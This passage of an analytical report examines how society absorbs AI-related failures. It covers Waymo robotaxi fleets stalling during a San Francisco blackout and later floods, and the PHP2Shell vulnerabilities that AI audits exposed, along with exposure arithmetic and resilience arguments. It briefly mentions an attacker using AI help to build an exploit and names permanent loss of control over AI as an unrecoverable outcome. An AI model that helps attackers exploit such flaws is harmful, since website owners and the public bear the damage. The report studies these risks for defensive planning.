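A simple model shows why fleet size matters. Suppose that during a blackout each car drives for an average of 20 minutes before it needs a confirmation, which takes an operator one minute to give. A company with ten cars and one operator gets a request about every two minutes, and on average fewer than one car is stopped. If all ten cars send requests at once, the last one waits ten minutes.

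Now suppose the company has 1,000 cars and 20 operators. On a normal day each car sends a request for help once every two hours, so the operators are busy only about 42% of the time and the staffing looks generous. In the blackout they can answer 20 requests a minute. Each car that gets an answer drives for 20 minutes before it sends another request, so only about 400 cars can be moving at any moment. The other 600 are stopped, and each waits about half an hour for an answer.

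Both fleets run the same software. Ten stopped cars can block at most ten junctions, and an ambulance can usually go round them. With 600 cars stopped, the ambulance and the tow trucks may have no clear route. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, made the same point about the real event, as quoted in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*: "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem."

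The invented company could avoid the queue by having about 50 operators on duty, but 30 of them would have almost nothing to do except in a rare blackout. Calling in extra staff is cheaper if they can start quickly. Waymo told the city's supervisors that it can add remote assistants as demand rises, but could not say how many people it had hired to handle surges.

The queue would also be shorter if the cars needed remote confirmation less often. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco who defended Waymo's performance, told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that the jams would have cleared if the cars could have proceeded without the extra check. He is probably right, but removing the check would change the worst case, not eliminate it. If the software misjudges a certain type of dark junction, a remote operator may catch the mistake. Without the check, every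 car in the fleet could make that mistake on the same evening, causing collisions rather than jams.

### Why a list of operating conditions goes out of date

A driverless car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to operate, typically including the area, types of road, speeds, weather and time of day. The company tests the car within those limits and has to keep it there or make sure that it stops safely if it leaves them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles publishes a description of these conditions for each company it has permitted to operate.

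Developers can use the same method for other AI systems. For the hypothetical invoice-paying agent, the list might add approved suppliers and two currencies to its limits of 10,000 dollars per invoice and 200 invoices a day. The developer sets a permitted range for each item, tests the agent within those ranges and decides what should happen outside them, such as sending an invoice in a third currency to a person. The list also makes a claim about the worst case easier to check, because it records the surroundings and scale of use the developer assumed.

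A dark traffic light was within Waymo's operating conditions, and a single car could deal with it. The trouble came from the number of cars that needed help at the same time. Lists of operating conditions usually leave out that number, so they can include a condition that is safe for each car but unsafe for the fleet.

Lists also go out of date when a service expands, because every new item brings situations that nobody wrote down. Once Waymo's cars began to use freeways, they met closed ramps, lanes marked off with cones, and police cars holding back traffic. New items also combine with old ones. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent make 1,024 combinations, and an eleventh raises that to 2,048. No company tests them all, so each has to judge which ones matter before it has any experience of the new item.

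In its January filing, Waymo opposed a requirement to publish later changes to its operating conditions. It also argued that an established operator should not have to attest to its road experience again after a change, because it already has that experience. That second argument is reasonable when a company adds a few streets of the same type, but much less convincing when it adds freeways, because even millions of miles on city streets provide no experience with closed ramps.

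### The same fleet in 2026

Waymo's most common response to a hazard in 2026 was to further restrict when and where its cars drove. On April 20 an empty car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the recall notice that Waymo filed with the federal road safety agency, covers 3,791 cars. According to the notice, Waymo applied an interim remedy the same day by excluding more of the times and places where a fast road might flood. This did not make the cars better at handling deep water. A month later they drove onto flooded roads again, and one in Atlanta entered water almost up to its headlights. Waymo then suspended service in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

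Waymo did attempt a real repair for freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April, in which cars drove past signs for closed ramps, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18, in which cars passed between cones into lanes with active construction. After the April events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some operational changes, but these evidently did not prevent the events in May. It restricted freeway driving again on May 19 and on June 16 began installing new software meant to recognise construction zones better and slow the car when it might be in one. Freeway driving started to resume on June 25, 37 days after the second restriction.

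This kept the fleet off freeways for five weeks and brought it back with a change to the driving itself, which is more than an earlier withdrawal did. But in November three Waymo cars entered another active construction zone on a freeway, and a fourth tried to pass highway patrol cars that were attempting to block Interstate 280. This time the state regulator barred the company's cars from freeways, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. The change to the driving did not end such events. It may have made them rarer, but nobody has published a rate for either period.

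The failure on the Fourth of July was closer to the one in December. After the fireworks in San Francisco, robotaxis sat in heavy traffic until some ran out of charge and stopped in the road. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that Waymo staff and the fire department needed several hours to reach the cars and remove them. Two other cars caught fire after driving over fireworks, though nobody was hurt. The improvements Waymo had announced after the blackout were of little use here, because better handling of dark traffic lights doesn't help a car with an empty battery. Trock does not say how many cars stopped, so we can't compare the number with the 62 retrievals in December. But taking several hours doesn't suggest that recovery had become faster, and this gridlock followed a scheduled public event.

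Waymo was quicker to pause service during the November storms. On November 18 it reduced the number of cars as a storm approached and paused the service shortly after 11 am, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). At least two cars still stalled. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) reports that one blocked traffic at a flooded intersection on Oak Street and the other stalled on Bayshore Boulevard. The following Sunday, Waymo announced that it would stop service at 4 am on Monday, November 23, ahead of storms and unusually high tides. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) describes that pause as indefinite.

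The company therefore went from suspending rides nearly an hour after its staff had lost control to suspending them before the bad weather arrived. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reports that it had also paused for a flash flood warning five days after the blackout. This is a real improvement for the streets, because cars in a depot can't block ambulances. But suspending rides early doesn't test recovery, so it is as unclear as it was in December 2025 how long Waymo would take to clear several hundred stalled cars.

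An early pause also leaves passengers without the service, which the company's critics can overlook. The passengers' curve drops by 100% for as long as the pause lasts. That matters little if the city has asked people to stay at home, as it did before the November 23 storms, and buses and human taxis are available. It would matter more in a city where robotaxis had replaced most of the alternatives.

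Withdrawing the cars works only when there is a warning, such as a storm forecast. An earthquake could strike while cars were in the middle of trips. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the December blackout also disrupted mobile phone networks. If an earthquake did the same on a larger scale, a car might be unable to reach an operator, however many were on duty. San Francisco's agencies point to the fires that followed the 1906 earthquake and want companies to show that they could move their cars off evacuation routes quickly.

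### What an 82% reduction in crashes leaves out

Waymo has strong evidence that its cars are safe on an ordinary day. It analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). The company told San Francisco's supervisors that its cars had 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths in the city.

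We can learn little from these figures about December 20, partly because they count only crashes. If a stationary robotaxi delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, the count would still be 180 even if the patient died.

The other reason is that 270 million miles is a large sample of ordinary driving but includes very few citywide emergencies. Crashes that involve different cars on different days are mostly independent, so each additional mile adds some information about them. In the blackout, 829 cars faced the same problem on the same evening, so together they count as one observation of how the fleet copes with such an event. A larger fleet drives more miles each year, but that doesn't increase the number of blackouts or earthquakes to learn from.

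Human drivers also get stuck in blackouts, and they certainly contributed to the jams that evening. But they make different decisions at dark junctions, and most of them get across, whereas cars running copies of one program are likely to hesitate for the same reason. Insured firms that share a model face a similar risk, because they can all suffer a loss when it fails.

Robotaxis might still save lives on average, even counting such events. Suppose a major earthquake has a 1% chance of striking the city each year, and a frozen fleet would then lead to 300 extra deaths. That averages three deaths a year, so a fleet that prevented ten fatal crashes a year would still save lives overall. But the city's hospitals and fire crews would have to deal with all 300 at once, and the yearly average doesn't show whether they could.

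Waymo says in its defence that the blackout was a "novel challenge" of unusual size, that its cars handled the vast majority of dark traffic signals correctly, and that the cars that stopped did so as a precaution. It apologised for what it called communication gaps. It has a team of incident managers on duty around the clock and has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars.

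Critics mostly reject the argument about novelty. Koopman called the failure "entirely foreseeable", Smart Cities Dive reports, and city officials had recorded dozens of unexpected stops by driverless cars before the state approved Waymo's commercial service in August 2023. Missy Cummings, who studies autonomous vehicles at George Mason University, sees the blackout as a reason to regulate how companies use remote operators, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Myrna Melgar, who chaired the city's hearing, thought Waymo's support system was adequate for daily use but not for a disaster.

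The critics have the better case on whether Waymo could have foreseen the problem. Blackouts are a familiar hazard, Waymo had already designed a rule for dark signals, and it knew how many cars and operators it had. It could have estimated in advance how many requests would arrive if a third of the city's lights failed. Their case is weaker if they treat the blackout as proof that the cars are unsafe in general, because one evening's failure does not negate the evidence on crashes.

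The remaining dispute is over who should check that the company is ready. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the new rules needed to address. The city's agencies want the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and to have companies test them with local officials, on paper and, where a city asks, on the road. A road test could supply the figures missing from December. Waymo could stop 50 empty cars at random places one night without warning its own operators, and the city could record how long it took for someone to answer the hotline and for the last car to move.

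## How well society absorbs a new AI capability: the PHP emergency of October 2026

No single company can repair the world's websites the way Waymo can call its whole fleet back to the depot. An estimated 70% of websites run on PHP, a programming language that a small team of developers maintains with support from a nonprofit, the PHP Foundation. On October 21, 2026, the PHP project released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run programs on a web server without logging in. Audits using AI models had revealed how dangerous the flaws were. Millions of servers then needed repair at the same time, whether or not their owners had ever used AI.

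Little damage is known so far. Six weeks after the fix, Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether this was a real emergency or an overreaction.

### From the first signs to the first victims

A PHP developer had noticed the first signs of the weakness in 2024 while fixing another problem, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The security team knew of no practical way to exploit it, and every repair they considered risked breaking other software. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation now calls the delay a "structural failure".

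In 2026 the foundation helped scan PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and on July 30 the security firm Calif began an audit. On August 11 Calif and OpenAI separately reported that the weakness from 2024 gave attackers a way in. The foundation's security staff made the repair their top priority and planned to publish it on October 22.

The secret was kept for ten weeks, then leaked two days before the planned date. Calif had published a video of its attack by mistake, and copies kept circulating after it deleted the original, as Greig reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026). The next morning, the foundation says, the software company Chainguard released its copy of the fix too early, so attackers could study it while other owners were still waiting. Chainguard did not answer Greig's request for comment. The PHP project brought its own release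 forward by a day.

Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws three days before the leak, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), so somebody had either heard of them early or found them independently. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes requests to the company's decoy servers. According to CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), its users' servers blocked 10,073 attack requests from 1,187 internet addresses in five days.

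Far fewer attacks are known to have succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*, describes how attackers ran 35 commands on decoys belonging to Adel Karimi, a security specialist at the AI company Perplexity. Karimi warned that the decoys' settings favoured the attack. The first report of real victims came from a single company, the Israeli security firm Dream. According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026), Dream found that an attacker with suspected links to China drew up a list of 240 targets and took over 25 servers in four countries, including three in an environment affiliated with the US government.

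| Date and time (UTC) | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 17 | Amazon records an attempted attack | InfoQ |
| October 20, about 15:00 | The flaws' identifying numbers begin to circulate online | The PHP Foundation |
| October 20, 21:57 | A request that resembles an attack reaches a decoy | OffSeq |
| October 21, 14:00 | PHP releases the fixes | CrowdSec |
| October 21 | Companies and governments take hundreds of websites offline | Greig |
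| October 24 | Attackers run commands on Karimi's decoys | Constantin |
| October 25 | Dream observes the attack on 25 real servers | The Hacker News |
| October 26 | The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists both flaws as exploited and gives federal agencies three days to fix them | Constantin |

### Measuring absorption

The time from disclosure to first attack is a common measure of how much warning defenders get. In this case, it depends on what counts as disclosure and what counts as an attack. The first suspicious request reached OffSeq's decoys seven hours after the leak, and the first confirmed success on a decoy came after about four days. Amazon's attempt came three days before the leak. The time to the first *successful* attack is probably the most useful of these measures for an owner deciding how fast to act, but nobody can know it until that attack has happened.

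The share of sites repaired by each day would show how fast defenders responded. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* measures this by scanning the internet and counts a service as repaired on the day a scan first finds a fixed version in place of an affected one. The method misses servers that hide their version. CrowdSec points out that owners can also believe they are safe too early, because an installed fix does nothing until they restart PHP. Many owners had trouble checking their own machines. InfoQ describes operators who spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell that it had arrived.

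The number of servers that needed the fix is also uncertain. VirusTotal (2026), a security service, found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them (15%) showed a version that the PHP project no longer supports. Cran (2026), in *PHP2Shell CVE-2026-109618 CVE-2026-109619*, puts the share on unsupported versions at about three in four, but only among services that disclose their version. Both figures can be right if most servers don't disclose their version. The share matters because the official fixes cover only supported versions. Greig cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about half of vulnerable systems may never receive a fix.

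Exposure is the daily number of unrepaired sites, added up over the whole period, so it depends on both how quickly sites are repaired and how many lag behind. The example below uses an invented group of 1,000 sites over the 90 days after a fix is released.

| When the owner repairs the site | Sites | Days exposed | Exposure (site-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 600 | 1 | 600 |
| After a week | 200 | 7 | 1,400 |
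| After a month | 100 | 30 | 3,000 |
| Not within 90 days | 100 | 90 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 14,000 |

After a month, owners have repaired 90% of the sites, but the remaining 10% account for 64% of the exposure. If the fastest 600 owners took half a day instead of a day, exposure would fall by 300 site-days. It would fall by 3,000 if 50 of the slowest owners finished at the one-month mark. If Talos is right about how many PHP systems will never get a fix, the slowest sites will account for an even larger share of the real total.

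Exposure also treats every day as equally dangerous, which it isn't. Let *U*(*d*) be the number of unrepaired sites on day *d*, and *h*(*d*) the chance that an attacker breaks into any one of them that day. As long as break-ins are rare,

$$\text{expected break-ins} \approx \sum_d U(d)\,h(d)$$

Suppose that once a working attack becomes public, each unrepaired site has a 0.1% chance of a break-in every day. If the attack becomes public on day 1, the group can expect about 14 break-ins. If it becomes public on day 31, only 100 sites are still exposed, for 60 days each, and the expected number is 6. A delay before attackers learn to use a flaw can therefore prevent many break-ins, but only if owners repair their sites in that time.

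The same reasoning applies to the time before the fix. The 71 days between the August reports and the release would add 71,000 site-days to the example, five times the total after the fix. Those days were probably much safer because few people knew about the flaws, but the attempt on October 17 is a reason not to treat the danger as zero.

### The cost of going offline

Operators deliberately cut off some of the service lost in October. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to Irei. Wikimedia took supporting services offline until it could repair them safely and warned that its wikis might go down too (EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026)). Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that banks in Japan went offline. A count of "hundreds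 of websites" gives a bank the same weight as a hobby page. To calculate the area lost on a recovery curve, we would need to know when each site closed and reopened and how many people normally use it.

If a day offline costs a shop $10,000 and a break-in would cost it $500,000, closing for the day is worthwhile when the chance of a break-in that day is above 2%. Judging by the known cases, the average risk was far lower. Even if all 25 servers that Dream reported were among VirusTotal's 5.1 million addresses, they would make up only about one in 200,000 of them. But for the 240 targets on the attacker's list, the risk was about one in ten.

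Owners also had to decide before they knew any of this. If the shop's owner thought there was a 10% chance that a reliable attack would spread that day, and that it would then hit 30% of unrepaired sites, the shop's estimated risk of being hit was 3%, and closing was sensible even though no such attack spread. Staying closed after the repair would have been harder to justify, as would closing a site that held nothing of value and was easy to rebuild.

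### Why there was so little damage

By October 30, a wave of mass hacks had been "largely averted", according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026). One possible reason is that the defences worked. PHP released its fix 23 hours after the leak, and CrowdSec had started filtering out attack requests nearly four hours before the fix. But the official fix can't be the whole explanation, because it didn't cover servers on unsupported versions, and there are no reports of mass break-ins among those either. Filters may have protected some of these servers, and others may have received unofficial repairs.

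The evidence for a shortage of capable attackers is better. Half of the addresses in CrowdSec's data sent only one request in five days, and only 24 ever sent ten or more to the same server. CrowdSec concludes that most attackers were testing, and that no public attack code worked reliably on an ordinary PHP server. Germany's cybersecurity agency also found the flaws harder to exploit than expected. However, some people clearly have the skill. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that the security firm Trail of Bits has an unreleased attack that its chief executive calls "production-grade". The attacker in Dream's account also had a private one, apparently built with help from AI.

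Security analyst Adrian Sanabria writes that "we lucked out", at least so far, because these flaws are very hard to exploit, a difficulty that defenders did nothing to create. React2Shell, an earlier flaw in web software, was easier to exploit, and the number of attacking addresses grew 27-fold between the second day and the sixth, according to CrowdSec. If the AI audits had found a PHP flaw that easy to exploit, the same leak and the same 23 hours could have done much more harm.

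It may also be too early to count. CrowdSec and SC Media UK wrote on October 26 that they knew of no publicly confirmed break-in on a real server, and Dream published its report of 25 the same day. Early counts can also be too high. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement linking an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell because it could not confirm how the attackers had got in. On October 26 the PHP project left a third, less serious flaw for a routine release (Constantin, 2026, *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*). Four weeks later Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported another related flaw.

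Investigators could distinguish some of these explanations by examining random samples of servers instead of waiting for victims to come forward. Suppose they checked 10,000 servers repaired in the first days and 10,000 similar unrepaired ones. If they found 3 break-ins in the repaired group and 300 in the other, the repairs had prevented many break-ins. If they found none in the repaired group and 3 in the other, there had been few capable attackers to stop. They would then need to repeat the check after six months and record when each break-in took place. If the count had risen from 3 to 300, they could tell from the dates whether the attacks had come late or the first check had missed them.

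Decoys would be more informative if researchers gave them the same mix of settings as real servers. Karimi's decoys showed that the attack can work but not how often. Luck is the hardest explanation to test, because one emergency is only one case. To test it, researchers would have to examine many serious flaws found with AI and record how many were easy to exploit.

### When the repair takes months

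On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced a security problem that no one can fix in a day. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* says that, while testing unreleased models, each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

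The replacement already exists, which is a large advantage over the PHP team's position in August, but installing it takes much longer than repairing PHP. A website's owner can repair PHP alone, while two computers that exchange encrypted messages must both support the new standard before either can stop using the old one. Both companies have moved up their own switch to the first half of 2027. If the 1,000 sites in the earlier example all switched on June 30, their exposure from the day of the announcement would be 207,000 site-days, nearly 15 times the total in the PHP example.

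Keeping the methods secret makes those days safer, but the secret has to last longer than the PHP one did. If a secret has a 1% chance of leaking each day, the chance of a leak is about 50% over the ten weeks the PHP secret lasted and about 88% over 207 days. The true rate for the cryptography findings may be much lower, since the companies have published no details and don't have to share a fix with dozens of distributors. Secrecy also keeps owners from learning which algorithms are weak, so they can't tell which systems to replace first.

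Replacing an encryption standard doesn't protect everything sent under the old one. Someone can record encrypted messages and keep them until there is a way to read them. A hospital that switched in 2027 could still lose the confidentiality of records it sent in 2026, and no backup would restore that confidentiality.

### The case for resilience, and its limits

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that society should prepare for harmful uses of AI as well as try to control who has it. Control becomes harder as more developers can build a given capability, and it also blocks good uses. They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability that has spread to a given extent, and they divide it into avoiding harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. In the PHP case, researchers who kept their attack code private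 helped avoid harmful use, the fixes and filters defended against it, and restoring a hacked site from a clean backup would remedy the damage.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) calls societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and urges institutional reform. PHP's history supports this view. A human developer noticed the weakness in 2024, but a small team with a poor way of making decisions left it open for two more years. The foundation has since hired more security staff, and the security team is moving from consensus to majority decisions. These changes cost far less than taking hundreds of websites offline, but they may not have been enough in 2024, when nobody had shown that the flaw was dangerous.

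Resilience also has an advantage when the worst case is hard to define. A tested backup helps after a ransomware attack, a faulty update or an AI agent's mistake, so its owner does not have to predict which will happen. A hospital that can work on paper for a week can cope with many failures that nobody has foreseen.

The main objection is that some harms, such as deaths, cannot be undone. Improving recovery may even increase harm if developers treat it as a reason to release riskier systems.

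This objection rules out relying on remedies alone, but it is weaker against resilience in the broader sense that Bernardi and colleagues use. If an AI-designed pathogen killed 1,000 people, spare hospital beds and fast vaccine production could still prevent the next million deaths. But repair would be impossible after human extinction, because no one would be left to carry it out, and in practice it would also be impossible after a permanent loss of control over AI systems. Only avoidance and defence can help against these outcomes, and they have to work the first time.

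Even when people can repair a harm, resilience depends on having enough time to adapt. The PHP project had ten weeks between the AI-assisted reports and the leak, and needed nearly all of them. An attacker with a more capable model could find a similar flaw and exploit it the same day.
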